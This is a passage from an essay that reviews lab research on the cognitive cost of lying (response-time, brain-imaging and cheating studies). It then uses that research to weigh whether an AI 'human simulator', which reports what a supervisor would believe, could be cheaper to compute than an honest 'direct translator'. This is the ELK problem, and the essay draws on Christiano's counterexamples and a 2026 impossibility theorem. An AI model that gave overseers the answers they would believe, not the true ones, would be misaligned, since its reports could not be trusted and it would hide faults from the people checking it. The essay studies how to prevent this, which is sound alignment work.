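It is less clear which part of theory of mind matters. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 Chinese children, aged just under four at the start, three times over about eight months. Children went on to lie more if they were better at holding back responses, or if they better understood that people want different things and that someone who hasn't seen a thing may not know about it. Understanding false beliefs didn't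 predict later lying, even though most lies are meant to produce a false belief.

This research is about whether children can lie, not how hard they find it. A skill can be essential to a task and still take almost no time once learned. Adults need to know grammar to lie, for example, but nobody thinks grammar is what slows them down. The results do suggest that if modelling the listener takes much effort anywhere, it is in long conversations with follow-up questions, which response-time tests leave out.

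### How much time a listener adds

To measure what modelling the listener adds, researchers would have to time true and false answers to the same questions, both with a listener who might disbelieve them and without one. The added time would be:

(lie − truth, with a listener) − (lie − truth, without a listener)

No published experiment seems to have measured how much of the mental effort of lying comes from modelling the listener. The closest is a brain-scanning study, *Neural mechanisms of deception in a social context* (Zheltyakova, Kireev and colleagues, 2020). In each round, participants saw how much money each of two options would bring them and an opponent. They then told the opponent, who couldn't see the amounts, which option would earn the opponent more. The opponent's choices were actually made at random by a computer.

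After sending each message, participants said which option they expected the opponent to choose. This let the researchers separate plain truths from true messages that participants expected the opponent to disbelieve, which amount to deceiving someone by telling the truth. The average times for 23 people were:

| Message | Average time | Longer than plain truth by |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, expecting the opponent to believe it | 2,565 ms | – |
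| Lie, expecting the opponent to believe it | 2,817 ms | 252 ms |
| Truth, expecting the opponent to disbelieve it | 3,091 ms | 526 ms |

A speaker telling a deceptive truth doesn't have to replace the true answer with a false one. Deceptive truths still took half a second longer than plain truths, which suggests that planning around what someone will believe takes time in itself. They also took longer than lies, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

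However, participants chose their own messages, and some choices were easier than others. In 18 of the 90 rounds, one option was better for both players, so participants had no reason to deceive. Plain truths may have been quick partly because they were common in those rounds. The researchers also had to exclude 10 of their 33 participants, who had told too few lies or too few deceptive truths.

The scans showed a similar pattern. The temporoparietal junction, an area towards the back of the brain that is active when people think about others' beliefs, was more active for both kinds of deception than for plain truths. Zheltyakova and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which the right temporoparietal junction was more active during lies than truths only when the task involved interacting with someone. That meta-analysis covered 24 imaging studies, according to *The Role of Cognition in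 Dishonest Behavior*. But another study found this activity only for harmful lies, so some of it may reflect moral judgement rather than reasoning about beliefs.

Other games with an opponent produced smaller differences. In *Internal cost of spontaneous deception revealed by ERPs and EEG spectral perturbations*, 45 people took 1,169 ms to send a message in the condition where they deceived most often (83% of the time) and 1,126 ms in the condition where they almost never did. This 43 ms difference includes all the extra time deceiving took, not just the time spent modelling the listener, and it is smaller than the average delay in the Sheffield test, where there is no listener. But the tasks are too different to conclude that a listener makes lying quicker.

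In *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*, players lied face to face to others who were trying to catch them, and took longer to start a lie than a true statement. The most successful liars had a shorter delay. Perhaps they found it easier to model their listeners, or had learned to hide a pause that listeners treat as a clue.

Falkiewicz and colleagues come closest to giving liars and truth-tellers the same listener. Their 39 participants went on imaginary speed dates with, for example, an atheist and a devout Catholic, and had to seem similar to each date. Someone who agreed with one date about religion would have to lie to the other. Half the participants worked out what each date wanted to hear, while the other half saw a cue before every question telling them whether to lie.

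For people who had to think about their dates, lies took 2.7% longer than truths the first time a question came up, which wasn't distinguishable from zero. For people who followed cues, lies took 9.3% longer. Both delays had disappeared by the second time. The people who had to think about their dates were also no slower overall than those who had cues. Fitting an answer to a listener seems to take little effort when the listener is a familiar type, and it may take the same effort whether the answer is true or false.

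The study is weak evidence, because it was small and the difference between the groups appeared only in an analysis the researchers added after their main prediction failed. But its truth-tellers were modelling their listeners too, which is a problem for step 2 that a larger study wouldn't remove.

### Truthful speakers have listeners too

Honest people think about their listeners all the time. Someone giving directions has to judge whether the other person knows the old post office, and a doctor explaining a diagnosis chooses words the patient will understand. Oey and colleagues adapted their model of lying from models of cooperative communication, in which speakers and listeners also reason about each other.

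This does take effort. Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd (2026), in *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, review experiments in which people were slower and made more mistakes when reasoning about another person's mind than about their own, or about a mechanical balance scale. But an honest speaker pays this cost as well, and whatever both speakers pay cancels out when one subtracts truthful times from lying times:

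extra cost of lying = holding back the truth + making up an answer + (liar's modelling − truth-teller's modelling)

Step 2 requires the difference in brackets to be large. Being understood contributes little to it, because liars and honest speakers both have to be understood. Being believed could contribute more. In the bear game, an honest reporter doesn't need to estimate whether the surveyor will believe the report, because an investigation would only confirm it. Honest senders in the marble game are in a similar position, because they get their points even when the receiver calls them liars.

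Honest people sometimes have to model the listener too. Tan and colleagues give the example of someone who forgot to buy their partner's favourite soda and considers saying that the shop was closed. This lie fails if the partner knows the opening hours. But if the shop really had closed early that day, an honest shopper would also have to anticipate the partner's doubt and mention the notice on the door.

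Listeners usually believe what people tell them. Top and colleagues describe Truth-Default Theory, which holds that the possibility of a lie often doesn't occur to a listener unless something arouses suspicion. As a result, neither honest speakers nor liars have to plan how to be believed, at least until the listener becomes suspicious.

A liar needs to find out what the listener has seen, because any fact the listener knows could expose the lie, whereas an honest speaker doesn't need to, because a true story can't conflict with other facts. The liar's risk grows with every follow-up question, which fits the finding that theory of mind matters most for children when they have to keep a lie up. Modelling the listener is therefore likely to take more effort for liars than for honest speakers mainly in long conversations or with suspicious listeners, but nobody has measured how much more.

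A human simulator has a similar task, which a direct translator can skip. But the translator still has to give an answer the supervisor will understand, so it also needs some model of how people use words.

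## When lying costs people little or nothing extra

In laboratory experiments, people take about a tenth of a second longer on average to lie than to tell the truth. In some experiments the delay almost disappears, and in at least one, people are slower to give true answers than false ones. These exceptions matter for step 1 because they help to separate two possible causes of the delay: lying itself, and the fact that the true answer usually comes to mind more easily than a false one.

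### Practising lies

In *The Ease of Lying* (2011), Verschuere, Spruyt and colleagues varied the proportion of lies in the Sheffield test. One group lied on half of the trials, another on three-quarters, and the last group on a quarter. Lying became harder for people who mostly told the truth, and the delay from lying almost disappeared for people who mostly lied.

This showed that lying is easier while people are lying often, but not whether it stays easier afterwards. *Learning to Lie* (Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues, 2012) therefore tested 42 students before, during and after training. The students answered questions about their day, such as "Did you drink water?" Everyone lied on half the trials before and after training, but during training the three groups lied on 75%, 50% or 25% of them.

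The researchers did this by treating two sets of questions differently. Everyone lied half the time on the balanced questions throughout. The drilled questions made up the rest: during training, one group always lied in answer to them, one group always told the truth, and the control group did each half the time. The delays in milliseconds were:

| Lies during training | Balanced, before | Balanced, during | Balanced, after | Drilled, before | Drilled, after |
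|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 222 | 53 | 180 | 111 | 24 |
| 50% | 148 | 145 | 171 | 226 | 131 |
| 25% | 163 | 239 | 127 | 189 | 269 |

On the balanced questions, the delay for frequent liars fell from 222 to 53 ms and then rose most of the way back, so these students hadn't become better liars in general. On the drilled questions, they were still almost as quick to lie as to tell the truth after the training ended. By then they had practised the same false answer to each of those questions six times. Someone who has said "no" to "Did you drink water?" that often may remember "no" without starting from the truth and reversing it.

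The evidence for the lasting effect is weaker than for the temporary one. Each group had only about 14 people, the groups already differed somewhat on the drilled questions before training, and they didn't differ significantly in how much they changed from before to after.

Hu, Chen and Fu (2012) tested more intensive practice in *A Repeated Lie Becomes a Truth?*. Participants had to claim a stranger's name, birth date and home town as their own and deny their real details. After 360 practice trials, the extra time 16 people took to lie fell from 109 to 16 ms, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Another 16 people got no practice, but were told that slow answers give liars away and asked to speed up. Their delay fell from 112 to 63 ms. Trying to answer faster therefore removed nearly half of the delay, and practice seems to have removed most of the rest.

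Two older studies found that practice didn't shorten the delay. Van Bockstaele and colleagues point out that participants in those studies practised lying and telling the truth about equally, so neither kind of answer gained an advantage.

People may also get better at lying by practising a different task. In *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects* (Mazzuca, Benassi and colleagues, 2021), one group practised pressing the left key when something appeared on the right, and the right key when it appeared on the left. Their delay in a later lying task fell from 584 ms to 392 ms, which would make sense if lying draws on a general ability to override the obvious response. But the delay also fell by 139 ms in a group that practised a non-spatial task and by 121 ms in a group that practised nothing. Although those two drops weren't statistically significant, they suggest that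 much of the improvement didn't come from the left-right practice.

### Faster lies or slower truths

If people lie about as quickly as they tell the truth, they may have learned to lie quickly, or something may have slowed their true answers. In *When deception becomes easy*, Van Bockstaele, Wilhelm and colleagues (2015) looked for two causes of slower true answers.

Switching between lying and telling the truth can hide part of the delay that lying causes in frequent liars. Someone who lies on three trials out of four will usually tell the truth just after a lie, so switching mostly slows their truthful answers. This effect cancels out only when lies and truths are equally common. In an experiment with 121 students, researchers made lies and truths strictly alternate on the trials they compared. Lying then took 88 ms longer than telling the truth for people who mostly lied, 95 ms longer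 for the control group and 57 ms longer for people who mostly told the truth, with no significant difference between the groups. Frequent liars did still make fewer extra errors when lying. Their error rate was 1.5 percentage points higher for lies than for truths, compared with 7.2 points higher for people who rarely lied.

The other possible cause was goal neglect, or losing track of an instruction that seldom applies. In a second experiment, 68 students saw the word "LIE" or "TRUTH" for one second before half of the questions. Without this reminder, the delay was 16 ms for frequent liars and 311 ms for people who mostly told the truth. With it, the delays were 166 ms and 126 ms, respectively.

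The separate times for lies and truths explain what happened to the frequent liars. The reminder barely affected their lies, which took 1,607 ms without it and 1,598 ms with it. But it cut the time for their true answers from 1,590 to 1,432 ms. Their delay had vanished because they were slow to tell the truth, having half forgotten that they might need to. (The reminder also gave people a second to prepare for a switch, so it may not have worked on memory for the instruction alone.)

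In *Lying and executive control* (2012), lying slowed people's answers more when they waited five to eight seconds between questions than when the next question came almost at once, perhaps because their attention drifted from the instruction to lie.

So the experiments that changed how often people lied are weaker evidence of fluent lying than they first appear. The research on false identities is better evidence. In Hu and colleagues' study, participants who had practiced took 521 ms to lie, while those who had only tried to hurry took 560 ms.

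### When an excuse comes more easily than the truth

In these experiments, practice made lying at best about as quick as telling the truth. *Information Manipulation Theory 2* (McCornack, Morrison and colleagues, 2014) allows for lies that are easier to tell than the truth. Under this theory, the effort of giving an answer, true or false, depends largely on how readily the speaker can retrieve the information in it.

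Suppose an employee arrives an hour late and the manager asks why. The employee had gone back to check the front door, found the spare key missing, and spent half an hour working out which relative had borrowed it. To answer honestly, the employee has to put these events in order and decide which of them the manager needs to hear. The lie "My train was cancelled" takes no such work, and the employee has probably said it before, on days when it was true. The theory also predicts that people who often get what they want by lying will keep lying, and so become well practised at it.

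Most laboratory tests could hardly detect lies of this kind, because they ask questions like "Did you have breakfast today?" The true answer is one word that almost everyone remembers, and Information Manipulation Theory 2 also predicts that lying will be harder in that situation. The delay usually found when people lie therefore isn't evidence against the theory.

Defenders of the view that lying takes more mental work can accept much of this. In ADCAT, the four-stage theory of lying, the extra load arises when the lie is complex, unfamiliar or unrehearsed, or when the liar is anxious or highly motivated. Under this theory, a simple or well-prepared lie might take less effort than the truth. Lie detection researchers also try to make prepared lies harder by asking questions the liar hasn't prepared for. If the manager asks which train it was, and whether the next one was crowded, the liar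 has to make up new details. The two theories differ more on how common easy lies are than on whether they exist, and experiments that time key presses can't settle how common they are.

*Lying upside-down*, a chapter in Foerster's doctoral dissertation (2019), gives some evidence that lying can be easier than telling the truth. Participants carried out a mission and had a false alibi to use when answering questions about it. Alex Fradera, writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that they answered more slowly and moved less directly towards the answer when telling the truth than when lying. According to Fradera, this may be because the alibi weakened their memory of what really happened, or because it became the first thing to come to mind.

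*Mapping the Information Flow Within Deceptive Messages* (2026) describes its study as the first formal test of Information Manipulation Theory 2, but the study concerns how people distort information, not how hard they find it to do so. One of its predictions is that deceptive messages contain outright falsehoods more often than vague statements, and vague statements more often than irrelevant ones.

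### Lies people choose to tell

The late employee chooses to lie, while most participants in laboratory tests lie because an experimenter asks them to. In *Memory-Based Deception Detection*, Geven, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues (2018) tested whether this difference matters. They gave 433 students a ten-question online quiz with a reward for a perfect score. Two of the questions, including one about who coined the word "dinosaur", were so obscure that hardly anyone could answer them without looking them up.

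The researchers told some students to cheat and let the rest decide whether to. Of those who could choose, 175 got both hard questions right, presumably by cheating, and 62 got neither. The students then took a Concealed Information Test in which they had to hide that they knew the correct answers.

For the two hard questions, students who had chosen to cheat took 21 ms longer to deny the correct answer than to deny wrong ones. The delay was 24 ms for students who had cheated because they were told to, and the data were 3.6 times more likely if the two groups didn't differ than if they did. For students who hadn't cheated, and so mostly didn't know the answers, the delay was only 2 ms.

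However, these students had chosen only to cheat. In the timed test, everyone denied knowing the answers because the researchers had told them to. The honest students were also 17 ms slower to deny the correct answers to easy questions, which they knew without cheating. The delay therefore seems to come from denying or recognising something familiar, however a person came to know it, rather than from the effort of deciding to deceive.

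When Williams and colleagues let people choose whether to lie, mainly the true answers slowed down. Brain scans also suggest that honesty can require control. *Different Neural Mechanisms Underlie Non-habitual Honesty and Non-habitual Cheating* (Speer, Smidts and Boksem, 2021) summarises the team's earlier study of people who were free to cheat, which focused on the inferior frontal gyrus, an area that helps people hold back responses. According to *Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty*, a commentary on that study, frequent cheaters were less likely to cheat on trials where this area was more active, while mostly honest people were more likely to cheat on such trials.

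Speer and colleagues conclude that people need control to depart from their own "moral default", whether that is honesty or cheating. This could help explain the earlier finding that stimulating the same area seemed to make people worse at telling the truth when told to. Speer and colleagues' results are correlational, though, and people may differ in how tempting they find the money as well as in their habits.

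Scans of chosen lies also show brain activity that has little to do with effort. In *Unfolding the Spatial and Temporal Neural Processing of Making Dishonest Choices*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2016) scanned 25 people playing an economic game. Dishonest choices produced more activity in the striatum, which responds to rewards, and in the anterior insula. *Contribution of self- and other-regarding motives to (dis)honesty* describes another game, in which parts of the prefrontal cortex were more active when people sent a deceptive message, as they are during instructed lies. But the right temporoparietal junction, which other researchers have linked to thinking about a listener's beliefs, was more active when people told the truth, so activity there is harder to read as a sign of the extra work of deceiving someone.

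### Whether the first impulse is to cheat

If telling the truth is the easy response, people who have no time to think should cheat less. In *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, Köbis, Verschuere and colleagues (2019) combined 73 experiments, with 12,711 participants, in which people could gain by being dishonest and researchers pushed some of them to rely on intuition. The most common method, used in 30 experiments, was to wear people out first, for example with a tiring task or lack of sleep. Fourteen experiments used time pressure, and seven used a distracting memory task.

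The effect of relying on intuition depended on who the lie would harm. When the victim was abstract, such as the research budget, intuition raised the odds of lying by 46%. For example, if 30% of people would lie after thinking about it, about 38% would lie on intuition. When the victim was an identifiable person, such as another participant, intuition had no significant effect. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people are immediately drawn to the money but also immediately reluctant to hurt a particular person, and that these two impulses can cancel out.

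However, only 16 of the 73 experiments had an identifiable victim, and the difference between the two kinds of victim was not quite statistically significant. The difference was much clearer in the seven most precise experiments, where intuition made people more honest towards an identifiable victim and less honest otherwise.

A later experiment found neither effect. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, had 764 people roll a virtual die on their phones and report the result, with higher numbers earning more. Some had 13 seconds to finish, and some believed their earnings would come out of another player's share. Among those who believed this, 31% cheated under time pressure and 29% without it. Among the others, whose victim was abstract, the figures were 23% and 20%. Time pressure made no significant difference, and people cheated more when another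 player would lose, perhaps because sharing a pot made the task feel like a contest.

This doesn't refute the meta-analysis, since participants may have suspected that the app was recording their rolls. But Cheng and colleagues, including Verschuere, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, also doubt the experiments behind it. Many of those experiments tired people out or used subtle cues meant to trigger intuition, and such methods have replicated poorly.

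Experiments with memory tasks often find that people lie less under mental load, contrary to the idea that cheating is intuitive. In *Limited capacity to lie*, 173 people rolled a die in private, and only those with an easy memory task reported suspiciously high numbers. Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022), in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, found less lying under heavier load in two of three similar experiments. No other participant stood to lose in either study, so based on the meta-analysis, we would expect load to increase lying.

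People may also differ in their first impulse. In *The acute effects of stress on dishonesty are moderated by individual differences*, stress led habitual cheaters to cheat much more and honest people to cheat slightly less, although the second effect depended more on which participants the researchers excluded. In *Cognitive control in honesty and dishonesty under different conflict scenarios*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2024) asked people which side of a square held more red dots, and a wrong answer could pay more than the right one. When the right answer was unclear, honest people took longer to respond than dishonest people.

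Lies can be slow even if most people feel an immediate urge to cheat. Someone who rolls a two and earns a dollar per point may want to say "six" straight away, but that answer conflicts with the number in front of them, so it may still take longer to give than the true one. Response-time experiments measure how long people take to give a false answer, whereas cheating experiments count how many people give one.

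A second task could therefore increase cheating by weakening people's restraint, or reduce it by making the lie harder to produce. Which effect is larger probably depends on the temptation and the lie, and this may be one reason the results conflict.

### How much of the delay is habit

People answer most questions truthfully, so they have had much more practice at telling the truth than at lying. This probably explains some of the delay usually seen when people lie in tests. Rehearsing a particular lie removes most of the delay, and people who rehearse an alibi can even give it faster than the truth. These results suggest that saying something false does not always take extra time.

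But habit doesn't explain all of it. Practice at lying did little for the balanced questions once training was over. People with more reason to be practised liars show the delay too: the offenders in *Psychopathic Traits and Their Relationship with the Cognitive Costs* were substantially slower when lying than when telling the truth, and made nearly twice as many errors. (The study had no comparison group, so their delay may still have been shorter than other people's.)

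A first-time lie also involves an extra step that has little to do with habit. Someone who drank a glass of water this morning remembers drinking it but has no memory of not drinking it, so they have to get the false answer by reversing the true one. *The dishonest mind set in sequence* (Foerster, Wirth and colleagues, 2016) traced most of the effects of dishonesty in its experiments to processing a negation. People would need the same step in a party game where everyone has to say the opposite of what they mean, even though nobody is being deceitful.

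The delay therefore seems to come mainly from having one answer ready and needing to give another. People usually have the true answer ready, because they remember it and have given true answers so often. Rehearsal can change which answer is ready, and a network gets far more rehearsal in training than any of these students did.

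## Whether a true answer is cheaper to compute than a predicted human answer

According to steps 3 and 4 of the argument, an AI system that says what its supervisor would believe has to model the supervisor, which takes more computation than saying what is true. Researchers can partly check this on paper by listing what each reporter has to do and counting the computation required. Christiano and colleagues did this for the example of the diamond in the vault. This section assumes for now that people made no mistakes in the training answers, so a human simulator gains nothing by copying their errors.

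### What each reporter has to work out

To make the counting easier, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor keeps its knowledge in a Bayes net, which is a set of variables, or nodes, with arrows showing which ones directly affect which others. One node might represent whether the diamond is in the room, and another the voltage on a wire. The predictor uses the footage so far and the planned actions to work out the probability of each value of the other nodes, including the footage to come. This process, called inference, can take a lot of computation. Predicting the footage from a given robbery is fairly easy, but it is hard to work backwards from footage to all the events that could have produced it.

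In this model, people also have a Bayes net, but its nodes differ from the predictor's. The direct translator calculates the human nodes it needs from the predictor's nodes. The human simulator copies only the footage and the actions into the human's net, then does inference over the whole net, even if the question concerns a single node.

No real network is as tidy as this. But Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works however the predictor works internally, so they reject a method if it fails in even one possible case. Their counterexamples show that an argument can fail, without showing that it usually does.

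Step 3 needs rewording. To draw conclusions from footage much as a person would, a network needs a person's knowledge and something like a person's reasoning, but it doesn't need to represent any person. A student who has learned long division from a teacher doesn't have to picture the teacher when dividing. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that explicitly predicting what humans think would be an extra step, which training would not favor if all the training answers are correct. The post treats the human simulator as one example of a broader class of reporters that work out answers themselves instead of reading them from the predictor.

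So step 3 holds only in a weak sense, because the simulator has to repeat human-like reasoning but may not have to model a listener. Step 4 then depends on whether this reasoning takes more computation than translation.

### Which reporter has the shorter description

The case for the translator starts from how much each reporter has to contain. A simulator needs the entire human model, with all its concepts and the relationships between them. A translator needs only a rule for finding each concept in the predictor. If the translator is simpler, developers could favour it by having training minimise

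error in the answers + λ × complexity of the reporter

where λ sets how heavily complexity counts. Both reporters answer the training questions equally well, so the simpler one wins. Developers could even train a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamonds are. The translator would then need rules for just a few concepts, while the simulator would still need the whole human model.

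Christiano and colleagues reply that the simulator's length depends only on the human's model, while the translator's can grow without any obvious limit. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor's nodes represent solid objects, the translator can pick out the people with a fairly short rule. If they represent molecules, the rule must specify which arrangements of molecules make up a person, and it may be longer still for atoms or physical fields. At some point the rule becomes longer than a description of how a human would answer.

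They admit that this example isn't realistic and that the physical world has a limited number of layers. But they find it plausible that translation is already quite complex for existing networks, whose inner workings are hard to understand.

In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021), Christiano writes the same argument as two formulas. Let *q* be a question and *ω* the footage. The human has a set of possible histories of the world, *s*, with probabilities *P*, and a rule *O* for what each history would look like on camera. The AI has its own versions, *s′*, *P′* and *O′*. Then:

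- Simulator's answer = Answer(*q*, *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = *ω*))
- Honest answer = Answer(*q*, *c*(*P′*(*s′* | *O′*(*s′*) = *ω*)))

The simulator takes the histories that a human would consider possible given the footage, and answers from those. The honest reporter takes the AI's own histories, converts them into human terms with a map *c*, and answers from the result. If the AI classifies plants without a category for trees, for example, *c* must specify which plants in the AI's histories count as trees. The simulator doesn't need *c*, which might be long.

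Christiano himself calls this argument "kind of shaky". Anyone who has the AI's world model and *c* can work out most of the human's world model, so including *c* might shorten the rest of the description by as much as *c* adds. Without specific examples of the two world models, it is hard to say which reporter is shorter.

One example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three short rules. Christiano and colleagues imagine people in this world who see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block and think in terms of objects, such as a small one that drifts diagonally. The predictor tracks every cell.

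To report on an object, the translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes it up, so its description grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator only has to store how objects behave, which takes less space relative to the pattern as objects get larger, so for large enough objects the translator's description is longer. The translator also takes longer to run, because it has to check every cell in the pattern, while the simulator compares a few objects with coarse measurements. The physics in this example has only three rules, so translation can be complicated even when the predictor relies on simple laws.

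### Making translation pay for itself

Christiano had earlier suggested a way to make up for the extra bits that translation requires. In the made-up figures from *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, the part of a system that answers honestly adds 10,000 bits and the part that predicts human answers adds 1,000. He proposes training both parts together, leaving the facts about people blank at first. Training then fills in those facts so that the two parts agree on questions with known answers.

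This saves space because most possible descriptions of people would have them using words wrongly. If only one description in 2^10,000 gets language right, requiring agreement supplies 10,000 bits that training would otherwise have to specify. For a world model of *N* bits, the total is

*N* + 10,000 + 1,000 − 10,000 = *N* + 1,000

which is the same as for a system with only the part that predicts human answers. Christiano expects this method to produce a tie at best. The saving also isn't free, since finding facts about people that make the two parts agree is a hard search. A system that stored the short description and repeated the search for every question would be very slow, so Christiano moves the search into training. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, he adds that the method doesn't seem to work when the AI's concepts differ from human ones.

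### Which reporter is faster to run

Step 4 is mainly about running time, and the translator seems faster because it only has to look the answer up. Developers could therefore penalise reporters for how much computation they use instead of how complex they are.

Christiano and colleagues point out in an appendix that a penalty on computation time works only if the reporter can vary how long it takes to answer, which a standard network can't do within a single forward pass.

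The counterexample about length seems to apply here too. If the predictor has ten trillion nodes, answering almost any question might involve looking at a great many of them. Even if each node takes very little work, the total could exceed the work of simulating a human.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that simulating a human always takes a million operations, and that the translator has to read one in every thousand of the predictor's nodes, at one operation each. The translator then takes less computation than the simulation if the predictor has fewer than a billion nodes, and more if it has over a billion.

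| Size of the predictor (invented) | Translating | Simulating | Cheaper reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million nodes | 1,000 operations | 1 million operations | Translator, by a factor of 1,000 |
| 1 billion nodes | 1 million operations | 1 million operations | Neither |
| 1 trillion nodes | 1 billion operations | 1 million operations | Simulator, by a factor of 1,000 |

The true answer takes less computation than the predicted human answer up to a billion nodes, beyond which it takes more. If this were realistic, experiments on small systems would support step 4 but mislead us about large ones.

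But the crossover depends heavily on how fast the computation needed for each kind of answer grows. If the number of operations for translation grew only with the square root of the predictor's size, it would still be 1,000 for the smallest system, but wouldn't reach a million until the predictor had a trillion nodes. If every answer were stored in one easily found place, the number might hardly grow at all, and the lines would never cross. Nobody has measured how much computation either kind of answer takes in a real network.

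The Alignment Research Center ran a competition for other methods of getting honest answers and received 197 proposals, many of which fail if simulation is much simpler and faster than translation. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state, since a simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. But a simulator could use that internal state to pick, at random, one of the situations a human would consider possible. This takes a little more computation, but still less than translation if simulating a human takes little enough.

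### Reusing work the predictor has already done

The simulator may need more than the fixed million operations in the example. Christiano and colleagues consider a simulator that does the best inference it can in the human's model, which may be necessary to match people's training answers. Suppose the training answer comes from someone who tampered with the camera using an obscure software flaw. A simulator that imitated a casual viewer would miss the flaw and get the answer wrong. To match the answer, the simulator would have to search for flaws much as a very thorough human would, which can take almost unlimited computation.

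The translator may not have to search at all. If the predictor has correctly forecast the faked footage, it must already have inferred the tampering in some form, and the translator can reuse that result. A larger predictor has probably done more inference that the translator can reuse, so this advantage may grow with the predictor's size, as does the computation needed for translation. In the example, if the simulator's computation also grew in proportion to the predictor's size, starting from the same million operations, the translator would need a thousandth as many operations as the simulator at every size.

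The training questions may not require such hard inference. Practically impossible problems, such as decoding an encrypted message shown on camera, give the translator no advantage, because the predictor can't solve them either and its state doesn't contain the answer. A useful question would have an answer that people know, and that takes a lot of computation to work out from the footage but little to get from the predictor's state. Translation also has to be the best way to save time, and the simulator may have faster shortcuts.

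Christiano and colleagues nevertheless say that this case "offers much more hope" than their earlier counterexamples, because they can't rule out that some set of training questions would give the translator a large enough advantage. In a footnote they accept that honesty is unlikely to be exactly the policy that takes the least computation. They would be happy if the reporter that takes the least computation contained a direct translator, because they think this would solve the hardest part of the problem. Step 4 is a stronger claim, that telling the truth already takes less computation, without anyone choosing the questions to make it so.

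They also discuss penalizing the reporter for the parts of the predictor's computation that it uses. The predictor might compute that a theft happens before it computes what the camera will show. A translator could then answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, while a simulator would have to wait for the complete footage, in case the thief's fake screen later rips and reveals the theft.

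This does not always favour the truth, because what a person will believe is sometimes settled before the facts are. For example, a thief might disable the camera perfectly and take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is disabled, the viewer is certain to keep seeing a diamond, but whether the diamond will be stolen is still undecided. The quickest reporter might look for proof either that the diamond is safe or that the viewer will think so, and answer "yes" as soon as it finds one. Such a reporter would be partly honest, but it would fail in the cases that matter, where the diamond is gone and the viewer can't tell.

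Comparing answers across many situations is another way to make simulation require more computation. Suppose that when the vault's controller repeatedly accesses a certain part of its memory, the chance of camera tampering rises to 49%, but people don't know that the two are connected. The vault also has a 1% chance of really stopping the thief. The footage then looks fine about half the time, and a simulator that knows only what people know will attribute this to tampering or to a successful defence, but hardly ever to both. It would report each 25% of the time and both together only 0.5% of the time, whereas two unrelated events that common should coincide about 6% of the time.

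A suspicious person could notice this pattern, so the simulator would need extra computation to hide it. Christiano and colleagues think it might do this with a model only twice the size of the human's, even if the predictor is a trillion times the size. The extra computation would then be small compared with that needed for translation. They describe their argument as "very far from watertight", and think that a better check might still give the translator a large advantage.

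### When the system already predicts people

The simulator can also reuse the predictor's computation. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano imagines training an AI both to make money and to answer questions, such as why Alice wired $1,000 to its owner. The AI has to predict people to make money. It can use the same machinery to predict which answer a person would give, but may have to build new machinery to put its own knowledge into words.

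This mostly affects the length of the description, and explains why Christiano's made-up figures allow only 1,000 bits for predicting human answers.

Running time has to be considered separately, because a predictor can contain a model of people without having run it. The vault's predictor forecasts footage, and it may never have calculated what a viewer would say about the diamond. In that case the simulator can use the predictor's model but still has to do the inference. If the predictor has already forecast the viewer's opinion, perhaps because a guard will act on it, the simulator can look that up just as the translator looks up the theft. If this lookup takes 100 operations (another invented figure), the crossover falls from a billion nodes to 100,000, and the simulator takes less computation than the translator for every system in the table.

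Christiano and colleagues think a reporter will almost inevitably reuse the predictor's model of people when developers train the two together. They leave this out of their main argument because a simulator may need less computation than a translator even if it has to model people from scratch. Preventing the reuse would therefore not be enough to make the reporter honest.

For step 4, this means that the true answer is not necessarily the one the system has already worked out. Which answer it has worked out depends on its task. A system that controls a chemical plant may have calculated the temperature in every pipe and nothing about its operators' opinions, but a system that writes advertisements may have done the opposite.

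### What the 2026 impossibility result rules out

Training may not favour true answers if they don't reliably take less computation than predicted human answers. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that adding more correct training answers can't guarantee that training favours them.

They describe the world with a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with extra nodes for the AI's decisions and for its score in training. They define an agent as a rule that assigns a way of behaving to every set of circumstances, and call it robustly capable if that behaviour always earns the best possible expected score. An answer is honest if it gives the value the agent itself considers most probable. Their version of the human simulator, which they call an evaluation simulator, gives the value the evaluator considers most probable.

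Suppose an AI learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. In training, reporting whether the code is correct and predicting what the engineer would say both earn a perfect score. They give different answers when the AI later receives code with faults too subtle for the engineer to spot.

The theorem covers any case like this, where the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training strategy doesn't distinguish between agents that are robustly capable in the training circumstances, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

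The proof compares two scoring rules. One rewards the answer most likely to be true, and the other rewards agreement with the evaluator. In training, the same behaviour earns the best score under both. An agent that always does as well as possible under the second rule is therefore also perfect under the first during training, so an indifferent strategy might produce it. That agent gives false answers wherever the evaluator is wrong.

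Friedl and colleagues call a strategy "indifferent" between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. They give the example of a strategy that isn't indifferent because it finishes only when the agent passes a certain level of capability, which only one of the two agents reaches.

The paper doesn't discuss a preference for less computation, but its definitions suggest how one would fit in. If developers know that training favours agents that compute less, and that the honest agent computes less, then training isn't indifferent and the theorem doesn't apply. If they know about the preference but not which agent computes less, then for all they know training might still produce either agent, so the theorem applies. If the evaluation simulator computes less, training isn't indifferent, but it favours the wrong agent.

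The abstract also limits the result to training that depends only on an agent's behaviour. An agent's behaviour here means which answers it gives, not how many operations it needs to produce them, so a penalty on computation falls outside that limit. The theorem therefore doesn't refute step 4. It does show that developers who want a guarantee need something like step 4, because the answers alone can't provide one. (Even then, the theorem rules out only certainty. A training method could produce honest agents nearly every time without contradicting it.)

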